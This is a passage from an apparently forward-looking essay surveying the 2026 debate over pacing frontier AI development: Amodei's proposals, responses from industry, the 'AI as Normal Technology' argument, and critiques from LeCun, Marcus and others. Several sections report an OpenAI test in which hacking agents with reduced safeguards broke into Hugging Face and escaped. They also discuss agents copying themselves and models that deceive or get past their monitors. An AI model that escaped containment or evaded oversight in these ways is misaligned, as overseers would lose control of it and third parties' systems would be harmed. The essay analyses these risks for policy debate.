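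That period runs from March to September 2027. The forecast assumes that agents' ability will grow quickly while their inclinations stay as bad as in July. OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability, so the attack may exaggerate what a released product would do. But companies will keep running tests like this one, and a single escape by a much stronger swarm might be enough to cause serious harm.

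Amodei proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Independent evaluators inside each company.** They would have the kind of access employees have, check that the company follows its own safety practices, and report incidents. They would also examine how the company trains its models, because an inspector who sees only a finished model may miss what went wrong earlier. Amodei's precedent is the bank supervisor who works alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, and it has since begun.
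2. **Coordination among companies in democratic countries.** They would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Rivals who agree to hold back their products risk breaking competition law, so this step needs the government's help.
3. **International coordination.** Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* lists four levels of ambition in the essay, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons up to a full pause. Amodei considers the last of these unlikely.

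Slowing the pace would not stop companies from training models. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, comparing a pause to stepping on the brakes. Pacing, in Eth's comparison, means not bolting a rocket engine to a car already going 65 miles per hour, at least until somebody can switch the rocket off.

### Support within the industry

Amodei's title echoes *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter released on July 28 in which employees of nearly a dozen AI companies ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it. Reported signature counts differ because people kept signing. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the first-day count of 1,134,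 the letter's page later showed 1,171, and Mowshowitz gave 1,224 on July 29 in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

The signatures are good evidence that many insiders expect AI research to speed up soon and are uneasy about it, but weaker evidence that the signatories want to slow down. As Mowshowitz points out, the letter calls for preparations but not for a change of pace now, so people who disagreed about the size of the danger could all sign it.

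OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not sign. In an interview released the same day, he said developers might have to pace themselves to give society time to prepare, but that this must not feel like collusion or like companies writing rules for their own benefit, according to ARY News' *'AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare'* (2026). In September he endorsed Amodei's essay and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI business, wrote "Dario is right", NDTV reports. Altman later said progress would remain rapid but should be slower than it could be, because monitoring systems and documenting the case for their safety have significant costs that he thought were well worth it, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

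Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, had proposed a standards body on July 14. As the Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?* describes it, the body would work with federal agencies and assess the most powerful models before their release. These assessments would catch some dangerous products, but on their own they would do little about a model that a company uses every day to build the next one and never releases, the process that worries Amodei most. They would also have missed the research model that mainly drove the July attack, because OpenAI used that model only internally, as Franzen reports.

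### Critics who want more than pacing

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic four days before Amodei's September essay. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He thought many people at OpenAI had not understood the stakes, while people at Anthropic understood them but believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes him as optimistic about agreements between American companies. He was less hopeful about preventing a global race, and he said that doing so might require costly measures such as a temporary ban on improving AI's abilities.

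Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in the company's alignment work, replied that Coxon was right about the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He considered the risk from present models low but worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. He wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning such a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one.

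Other insiders have given higher numbers for vaguer events. Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, and Musk has put the chance of AI destroying humanity as high as 20%. Amodei's figure could include outcomes that leave most people alive, such as a lasting dictatorship or an economic collapse, so he isn't necessarily more pessimistic than Hubinger about extinction.

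Coxon and Hubinger hold similar views of the danger, but one left while the other stayed. The choice depends largely on what would happen if a careful company dropped out. In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its safety charter a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks. According to the Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), the company's reason was that less cautious rivals would dominate the industry if it paused alone. That may be true, but every company that considers itself more careful than its rivals can give the same reason, and if they all act on it, none of them will stop.

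Eli Lifland argues for reversing the plan's order in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), a response from the forecasting group AI Futures Project to Amodei's follow-up essay of November 30. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a slowdown. Lifland thinks development should resume only if the talks fail and China seems determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as the United States can manage without losing.

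### Rivals who may not slow down

Other critics doubt that anyone will slow down. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposes a coordinated slowdown, and President Trump rejected the idea within days. Some also suspect that the plan suits the company that is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, gives this suspicion as a reason not to let the industry regulate itself.

China is the harder problem. Amodei wants democracies to slow down but also to keep their lead over China as large as possible by restricting exports of advanced chips and guarding against model theft. These aims can be compatible, since a larger lead gives democracies more time to spend on safety. But the restrictions also give China a reason to distrust the third step. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes a Global Times article that treated Amodei's essay as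 an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly.

The New Indian Express makes the point with a model of a two-player race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. Each side's choice depends on the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and doubt about whether the prize exists. One possible outcome is that the leader pauses and the follower sprints to catch up. Amodei expects this and plans to prevent it by limiting the follower's chips. But in the model, the sprint ends when the follower decides a catastrophe would be worse than it had thought. If that is right, showing Beijing the evidence from incidents such as the July attack could do more than another round of export controls.

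Any agreement also needs a way to detect cheating. The 1963 treaty on nuclear testing left out underground explosions because other countries could not detect them from a distance. The speed at which AI improves itself is also hard to detect from a distance, since a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. On-site evaluators could tell the difference, but China would have to let them in.

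### What the extra months would have to achieve

Even if everyone slowed down, the extra time would help only if people could use it to make AI safer. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the day were too weak to deceive anyone or hack anything. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

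The case for continuing at a slower pace depends on what researchers learn from current models carrying over to much more capable ones. Some of it probably will. A better method for reading a model's internal workings, or a test environment that agents cannot break out of, might be useful for several generations of models. Evidence that a model behaves well is less likely to carry over if MIRI is right that a patient, hostile system would behave well too.

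The delay also has to be long enough, and the waits now proposed or being tried are much shorter than a year or two. In his November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) again rejects a pause and argues that the right choices can make the risks "very small". He suggests a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

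Lifland ran these measures through a forecasting model. If the 60-to-90-day wait began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. Anthropic also postponed a large training run by six weeks, but its other research continued, so the estimated delay is only two or three days. These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the last is slightly too low. A regulator could lengthen the wait, but even the high estimate for the 60-to-90-day wait is well short of Amodei's year.

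The value of five extra months depends on how hard alignment is. Suppose dangerous AI is a year away and alignment is equally likely to take any length of time up to two years. Five extra months would then raise the chance of finishing in time from 50% to 71%. If alignment could take anything up to ten years, the same five months would raise the chance only from 10% to 14%. Lifland expects the work to take many years, longer than the American lead over China would last, and so thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. Much of the disagreement over pacing is therefore about how long alignment research, which nobody has completed before, will take.

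A slowdown must also hold back AI capabilities more than it holds back safety research. Amodei's waiting period would help here, because it would stop a company from using a new model to make later ones more capable but still let safety researchers use it. The rule will be hard to enforce, since an agent that finds faults in training code helps with both capabilities and safety research.

Finally, developers would have to be willing to extend the slowdown if the work was not finished by the end of it. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. But Anthropic dropped its pledge to halt in February on the grounds that less careful rivals would take over, and that reasoning would apply just as well at the end of a slowdown.

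## The case that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think much less depends on how quickly companies make AI more capable than people who want a moratorium or a slower pace believe. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and argue that doing so requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

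### Why adoption might take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor split technological progress into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use, often with changes to laws, habits and how companies work. For the online shop, the model is the invention and the agent that repairs checkout code is the product. The shop adopts the agent when its programmers start to rely on it. Diffusion would mean thousands of firms changing how they hire, supervise and check work because of such agents.

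AI methods can improve suddenly, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect putting them to use to take decades, as it did with electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station opened, electric power barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners who installed it gained little until they rearranged whole factories around production lines, which also meant hiring and training workers differently.

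Where mistakes can do serious harm, caution slows adoption further. Epic, a health software company, developed a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old.

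AI products also have to be improved through use in the real world. The program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after only hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of trial and correction, but the process took more than two decades because developers could not put many cars on the road until earlier versions had proved safe.

Unlike electricity, a new AI model is available to anyone with a browser on the day it comes out. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that having access to a model does not mean using it much. In August 2024 about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. That estimate is more than two years old and is a poor guide to agents, because they can work for hours after a person spends a minute giving instructions.

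### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think that power, the ability to change one's environment, is what counts, whereas Good's argument for an intelligence explosion assumes that it is intelligence. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another of these tools, so they think the fair comparison is between an AI acting alone and people using AI. They see no useful sense in which the AI alone is more intelligent than people using AI.

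Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But they argue that a capable system still has to gain power before it can cause a catastrophe, and they would rather keep it from gaining that power. MIRI expects a sufficiently capable system to gain power whatever people do, so it thinks the outcome depends entirely on what the system would do with it.

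Chess is a problem for this view, since a human who teams up with a chess program can hardly do better than play the program's moves. Narayanan and Kapoor think few real tasks are like that. When a task needs superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and people stay in charge of the whole. This is Narayanan and Kapoor's answer to Wiener's worry about acting in time. They also predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

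The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, objected that evolution never selected people for forecasting skill, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit of that skill. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they meant trained teams using simple software, not human biology. They think chance limits how accurate forecasts can be, and that such teams have nearly reached that limit. This part of the argument, at least, can be tested using scores from forecasting contests.

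A harder problem is that some capabilities are ways of getting power. An agent good enough at hacking can get access nobody gave it, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Keeping power away from AI therefore depends on how well people can secure everything it might reach.

### Control by ordinary engineering

Narayanan and Kapoor think that most of the useful methods for controlling AI lie between the two extremes that discussions tend to focus on, and that engineers in other fields have already worked out many of these methods. One extreme is to align the model and then trust its decisions. The other is to have a person approve every action, but the person soon approves everything without looking, or the firm loses business to a less careful rival.

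Suppose the online shop lets its agent issue refunds. The shop can apply several safeguards without knowing what goals the agent picked up in training. Under the security principle of least privilege, the agent can see the orders it needs but not the payroll. A circuit breaker stops it if refunds pass $5,000 in an hour, and a fail-safe sends customers to a person if the software malfunctions. Each refund stays reversible for a day, a simpler AI system flags unusual ones, and an auditor checks a sample every month.

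Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that alignment could ever be a sufficient defence. A request for a persuasive email may come from a marketer or from a thief after passwords, and the model cannot distinguish between them. Refusing would deny honest users a legitimate service, but complying could help the thief. Email filters and secure browsers stop the attack later, whether a person or an AI wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor expect defences of this kind to work against misaligned AI as well.

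Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an important but ordinary engineering problem. They point out that developers can examine a model's internals and that better AI also helps to detect deception. The patient, hostile system that MIRI describes would be a severe test of these methods. Whether detection will keep up is an empirical question, and past success in controlling other software doesn't settle it, because that software was not trying to get past its monitors.

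### Why firms would keep people in charge

"AI as Normal Technology" gives a mostly commercial reason to expect that people will keep AI under control. It argues that poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth using, so a growing share of human work will consist of telling AI systems exactly what to do and checking that they do it. It also argues that a system has to work reliably on small jobs before anyone gives it large ones. In the paper's example, a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignores traffic laws on the way. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anybody put it in charge of a factory.

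For this reason they call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could establish whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then settled whether it would.

"AI as Normal Technology" draws its best evidence that carelessness costs companies money from the self-driving industry. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. But the paper concedes that social media companies had little reason to be careful, and that regulators were slow to act, because harm from a recommendation algorithm is harder to trace to a company than a car crash is. It predicts that some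 uses of AI will resemble self-driving cars and others social media, and it calls for regulation where companies lack a reason to be careful. It leaves out military AI, which is a large exclusion because armies face very different competitive pressures from taxi companies.

### Resilience instead of restrictions

Nonproliferation policies limit who can have powerful AI, for example through licences or a ban on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so restrictions would have to become ever harsher to work. If only a few companies could build models, a flaw in one model would also expose everyone who relied on it.

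They developed this argument in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the writer Derek Thompson published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. Thompson accepted that AI would change the labour market slowly but thought its unforeseen dangers justified extraordinary restrictions on what companies may release. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, the physical bottleneck that makes nuclear controls at least partly enforceable, and that open models are only months behind the best closed ones. They instead favour funding security testing in schools, hospitals and power grids, rewarding people who report software flaws, and screening orders for synthetic biology materials. They note that the US government once restricted encryption software because criminals might use it. Officials and courts later eased the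 restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede in the same essay that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. Decades of gradual adoption may protect jobs, but they don't prevent misuse, so the argument about safety has to rest on defence. They also admit that resilience needs many agencies to work together, that the American government is bad at this, and that its efforts so far have been underwhelming. The hospitals they worry about could therefore still be undefended when the attacks come. A few months of restricted access might help those defenders, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that early testing of new models could give defenders some time.

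The two policies also conflict, and governments can't avoid choosing between them by doing half of each. Encouraging open models spreads the means of defence and keeps power from concentrating in a few companies, but Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that it could make a superintelligence harder to control.

### What "normal" does not mean

Many readers took the title to mean that AI is unimportant. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor write that unpredictable social effects are typical of powerful technologies, from cars to social media, and that they would have called the essay "AI as Technology" if that had made the contrast with superintelligence clear enough. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, fairly objects that "normal" is a strange description if AI systems will be able to replace people in much of what they do within a few decades. The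 word describes how Narayanan and Kapoor think society should handle AI, and it is a bad guide to how much change they expect.

The authors expect AI's effects to be gradual even if capabilities advance rapidly, but they are also misread as expecting progress to stall. They found it odd that interest in the essay rose after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025. For the same reason, they say, a breakthrough tomorrow should not make anyone doubt them. This leaves them open to a milder version of the charge that critics bring against MIRI, that no laboratory result could prove their view wrong.

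Narayanan and Kapoor point out that their economic argument, about barriers to adoption, overlaps very little with their safety argument, about controlling AI without fully aligning it. A reader can therefore accept one without the other. Many readers, including Thompson, accept only the economic argument.

### What both sides accept

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with three authors of AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. Kokotajlo and Lifland were two of the three. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* uses "strong AGI" for AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. All five authors, along with the researcher Nicholas Carlini, who wrote the first draft, agree on these points:

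1. Before strong AGI, AI is a normal technology.
2. Strong AGI that arrived and went into use within the next decade would not be normal.
3. AI will probably match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks soon, possibly by 2027 or 2028.
4. Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, and AI may still fail then at simple jobs such as booking a flight.
5. AI will matter at least as much as the internet.
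6. Nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.
7. Today's AI must not have autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons or data centres.
8. Developers should disclose their safety measures and let independent auditors in, and whistleblowers need better protection.
9. Governments need enough expertise to follow what the industry is doing.
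10. The spread of AI through the economy is generally good.
11. A secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, and governments should watch for one.

On the second point, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that strong AGI within a decade would mean their framework had broken down or stopped being useful. They don't expect it, because they think a company can't produce strong AGI in the laboratory alone and would need real-world feedback, which takes time. AI 2027 predicts that automated research will produce it much sooner. On the sixth point, both sides want safeguards that work on misaligned systems, but AI 2027 predicts that every safeguard other than alignment will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

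### Objections to the speed limits

AI may be able to speed up its own adoption. Factories took decades to use electricity well because people had to work out how to reorganise them. An AI that could learn a firm's unwritten habits as well as a good employee might do the reorganising itself. Alexander, writing for the AI 2027 team in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to become so capable that estimates of what it cannot do are "moot".

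Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits lie outside the AI, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks are obvious. New drugs must be tested on people, and in competitive fields such as law, faster work by one side may only lead the other to produce more. The reply is persuasive for hospitals and courts but weaker for new software companies, which have no old routines to change and few regulators to satisfy, and can take customers from slower companies.

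Software is also where companies delegate most freely. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents at OpenAI complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, and that some AI researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. But the same agents fail 75% of complex coding tasks in one category, and OpenAI says people are still central to the work.

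Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly point out that agents still fail and that people still supervise them. But Narayanan acknowledged in his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, that AI abilities were advancing very rapidly in software engineering and AI research, and that these fields were having to adapt first. And a company that gives agents this much work while they fail more than half the time is relying on people to catch the mistakes, rather than waiting for the agents to become reliable. That is reasonable when the mistake is a faulty program, but much less so when an agent can reach other companies' computers.

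The most serious objection is that AI can be dangerous inside the company developing it, without being widely adopted. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor summarise their thesis by saying that AI's benefits and risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". The July attack on Hugging Face came out of an OpenAI test, not a released product. One could call the test a deployment, since the agents had tools and found a way out. But then a dangerous deployment can happen within a single company in days, and slow adoption elsewhere would not prevent it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that fully self-improving AI might raise the risk of people losing control, and the work leading up to such AI would also happen inside companies.

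Narayanan and Kapoor considered a similar case in their original essay, an agent that escapes and copies itself, and proposed strengthening whatever it might attack. Better security would protect a company like Hugging Face from both criminals and runaway agents. They also want companies to publish safety incidents and new capabilities quickly, so that outsiders learn of a danger before it spreads beyond the company. This is a reasonable plan against agents like July's, but it would work against a much more capable swarm only if defenders had already used comparable AI to repair their systems, many of which Narayanan and Kapoor think are badly defended.

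### Where the authors stand now

As of August 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor had not changed their minds, but they had become more explicit about what might prove them wrong. In the 2025 guide, they wrote that their thesis held even if AI began to improve itself, and admitted only in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong in that case. In his July keynote, Narayanan made the exception part of the main claim, saying that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He took that possibility seriously but was not very worried about it, and he argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

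The next month they published evidence in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. Their team gave agents the research questions from two unpublished AI papers, with six days and thousands of dollars to answer them. The papers' original authors reviewed and rejected both attempts. The agents had some impressive ideas but dropped the most ambitious within a day, and when criticised they added caveats instead of trying something new. They also left more than half of one budget unspent. The sample was small, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. Still, the agents failed at choosing what to pursue and when to backtrack, which AI would have to do well to run its own research.

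## Other grounds for scepticism

Narayanan and Kapoor base their case on how people adopt and secure AI. Other sceptics argue that today's kind of AI cannot become dangerously autonomous, that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, that the warnings serve the companies issuing them, or that delay would do more harm than it prevents. People often treat these arguments as one, but only the claim about today's AI mainly concerns the size of the risk.

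### Agents without a model of the world

Yann LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, does not share their fears. He left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion to build a different kind of AI. At Davos in January 2026, he said that large language models would never reach humanlike intelligence (Fortune, 2026).

Yann LeCun's main reason for scepticism is that current AI agents cannot plan. In a lecture covered in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he defined a world model as a system that takes the present state of the world and a proposed action, and predicts the resulting state. A system with a good world model can compare actions before taking any. LeCun said almost no current agents can do this. 鉅亨網's *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步*, a Chinese-language account of an interview with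 him, gives the example of someone asking whether to walk to a car wash 100 metres away. Many models recommend walking because it is close, without accounting for the need to get the car there too. LeCun thinks written reasoning does not solve the problem, because the model still chooses the plan that sounds best without working out what would happen if somebody carried it out.

If this is right, agents built on language models should fail at long jobs in which every action changes the situation, but they often succeed at such jobs in software. The July attack on Hugging Face, for example, would have been hard for agents that couldn't predict the results of their actions. But LeCun had already made an exception for software. According to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he said in Seoul on October 12 that predicting the next word works very well for programming and mathematics, whose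 sequences are predictable, and much less well for the physical world.

On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. Elon Musk said superintelligence had arrived. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes LeCun's reply that there was still no level-5 car (one able to drive itself anywhere in any conditions), although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours. One reader pointed out that the 17-year-old has also had 17 years of training. Another said that self-driving taxis already outperform human drivers.

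LeCun's claim therefore holds up best for the physical world, but an agent doesn't need hands to steal passwords, spend cryptocurrency or copy itself to another computer. Clumsiness with objects is a real obstacle to the late stages of MIRI's scenario, in which an AI runs its own factories, though hardly to the botnet that Amodei fears.

LeCun calls language models intrinsically unsafe and mentions coding agents that have wiped hard drives by mistake, but he denies that such failures threaten humanity. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* that LeCun has "zero concerns" about the recent incidents, which he blames on badly designed test environments.

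His proposed replacement, "objective-driven AI", would simulate many sequences of actions, discard those that break a safety constraint, and choose the one that comes closest to its goal. He admits that designers could specify the objective wrongly or that the world model could make bad predictions, but he thinks engineers could find and correct such faults more easily than those in a language model. MIRI thinks the danger comes from exactly this kind of machine, one that searches for the most effective way to reach a goal. LeCun's reassurance about present systems would therefore no longer apply if his own company succeeded. He expects everyone to see the need for a new approach by early 2027, but he does not expect a working solution by then.

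### Work that a computer can check

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, thinks their record is uneven because they advance fastest where a computer can check the answer. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but doubts that the method will carry over to other fields. Alpöge and Claude relied on Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify each step of a proof, and on a library of over two million lines of formalised mathematics that hundreds of people had built over several years. Medicine and business have nothing comparable. Marcus is reminded of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 but proved useful for little else.

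He also emphasises that a brilliant mathematician guided the work for months. Alpöge's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, only partly supports this. Alpöge steered the work toward a promising analogy with a simpler problem, but he writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and suggested a step that he expected to astonish other mathematicians.

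Other evidence from 2026 fits Marcus's division fairly well. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), an August review of earlier forecasts, notes that several AI systems got full marks at that summer's International Mathematical Olympiad. But no model could turn a one-paragraph request into a text adventure game with ten hours of excellent play. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026 agents will have even odds of completing easily checked software jobs that would take a person years. For a 90% success rate, the forecast falls to jobs that would take a person hours or days. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* reports that agents finished only about one task in four on a Berkeley benchmark made from professionals' real assignments, though the test predates the autumn's strongest models.

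But some of the most dangerous work is also easy to check. A hacking attempt has clearly succeeded if the agent gets into the computer. Yudkowsky responded to the Riemann proof by arguing that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. If Marcus is right about where AI improves, security engineers have more reason for concern than novelists or contract lawyers do.

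Marcus has also bet on the broader question of whether AI will become general. In December 2024 he and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, agreed on ten tasks, including following the plot of a new film, writing a legal brief without inventing cases, and making a Nobel-calibre discovery with little or no human help. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000. At those odds, Brundage would need to be about 91% confident of winning for the bet to make financial sense.

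An independent review, *2025 in AI predictions*, found that AI could perhaps do one of the tasks by the end of 2025. Another task, converting published proofs into a form that a computer can check, looks much closer now that Claude has helped to produce 17.4 million lines of Lean, by the count in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). But even a clear win for Marcus would not show that agents are harmless, because none of the ten tasks involves breaking into a computer, deceiving anyone or avoiding shutdown.

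### Attention to present harms

The "stochastic parrots" in Aaronson's ironic title come from a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. They used the phrase for systems that string words together from statistical patterns without understanding them. The label looks much less apt after the Riemann proof, but their argument about harm does not depend on the label. In 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, the four replied that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers. They wanted regulators to deal with the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of people's data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few companies.

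Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in a survey that asked about extinction and later regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he calls vague talk of extinction a smokescreen that hides more urgent problems. Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replies that the different concerns together are a reason to be careful.

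The argument that worrying about extinction distracts from present harms is about which problems to address first, and it does not show that the risk from autonomous agents is any lower. A government might reasonably spend its next million on tackling biased hiring software even if it put the chance of extinction at 10%. The argument depends on one factual premise, that people who worry about extinction give less attention to other problems.

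Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested that premise in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people headlines about AI as a catastrophe, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which still concerned them much more. This is good evidence about newspaper readers but weaker evidence about legislators and foundations, because a committee with time for only one bill has to choose which risks to address.

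LeCun thinks the fear of AI is itself harmful. He told Axios, in *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), that some high-school students are depressed because they have read that AI will cause human extinction. That would be a reason to speak carefully about the risk, however large or small it is.

With agents, concerns about present harms and about future misalignment often lead to the same measures. A rule that keeps an agent out of customers' files protects their privacy now and limits what a misaligned agent could do later. Margaret Mitchell co-wrote both the reply to the pause letter and the paper against fully autonomous agents.

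### Who gains from the warnings

LeCun says in Capacity's *Don't listen to CEOs* that chief executives have an interest in exaggerating the power of what they sell. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, in which an industry steers regulation to its own advantage. Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, has a narrower objection. He supports independent evaluations but opposes limits negotiated by the leading AI companies, according to Asianet Newsable (2026). "Preserving a company's commercial advantage is not a safety objective," he wrote after Amodei's September essay.

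Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that researchers with nothing to sell are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or higher. Hinton left Google to warn about AI, and Kokotajlo risked $2 million in equity by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI. Alexander adds that company leaders were worried before they had companies. Amodei, who did not then work in technology, discussed the danger of superintelligence with Yudkowsky in 2013. By 2017 he was saying publicly that competing AI developers would need to cooperate on safety.

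This is a convincing answer to anyone who thinks the fear is an act. It is also hard to see Amodei's September essay as a sales pitch, since several major AI stocks fell by 4% to 8% after it. Alexander's evidence is less useful for deciding whether the fear is justified. People who believed early on that AI would be enormously powerful were more likely than others to found AI companies, so we would expect founders to hold such beliefs whether or not the beliefs were right. The unaffiliated researchers are not a perfectly neutral group either. Mitchell complained that an earlier survey by the same team left out the main conferences on AI ethics, whose participants might have answered differently.

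Sincerity doesn't rule out Dorsey's charge of regulatory capture, either, because people can honestly fear a technology and still write rules that suit their own company. If every developer had to spend $10 million a year on audits, Anthropic would barely notice, but a startup with $5 million in the bank would close. A limit on how quickly the best models may improve has the opposite effect, because it holds back the leaders while others catch up. Amodei's plan includes both kinds of measure, so the charge has to be judged separately for each. Even some people who fear AI take the charge seriously. In a discussion of the LessWrong post *AI regulation is unsafe*, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo wrote that supporters of regulation had not thought much about how capture might make the danger worse.

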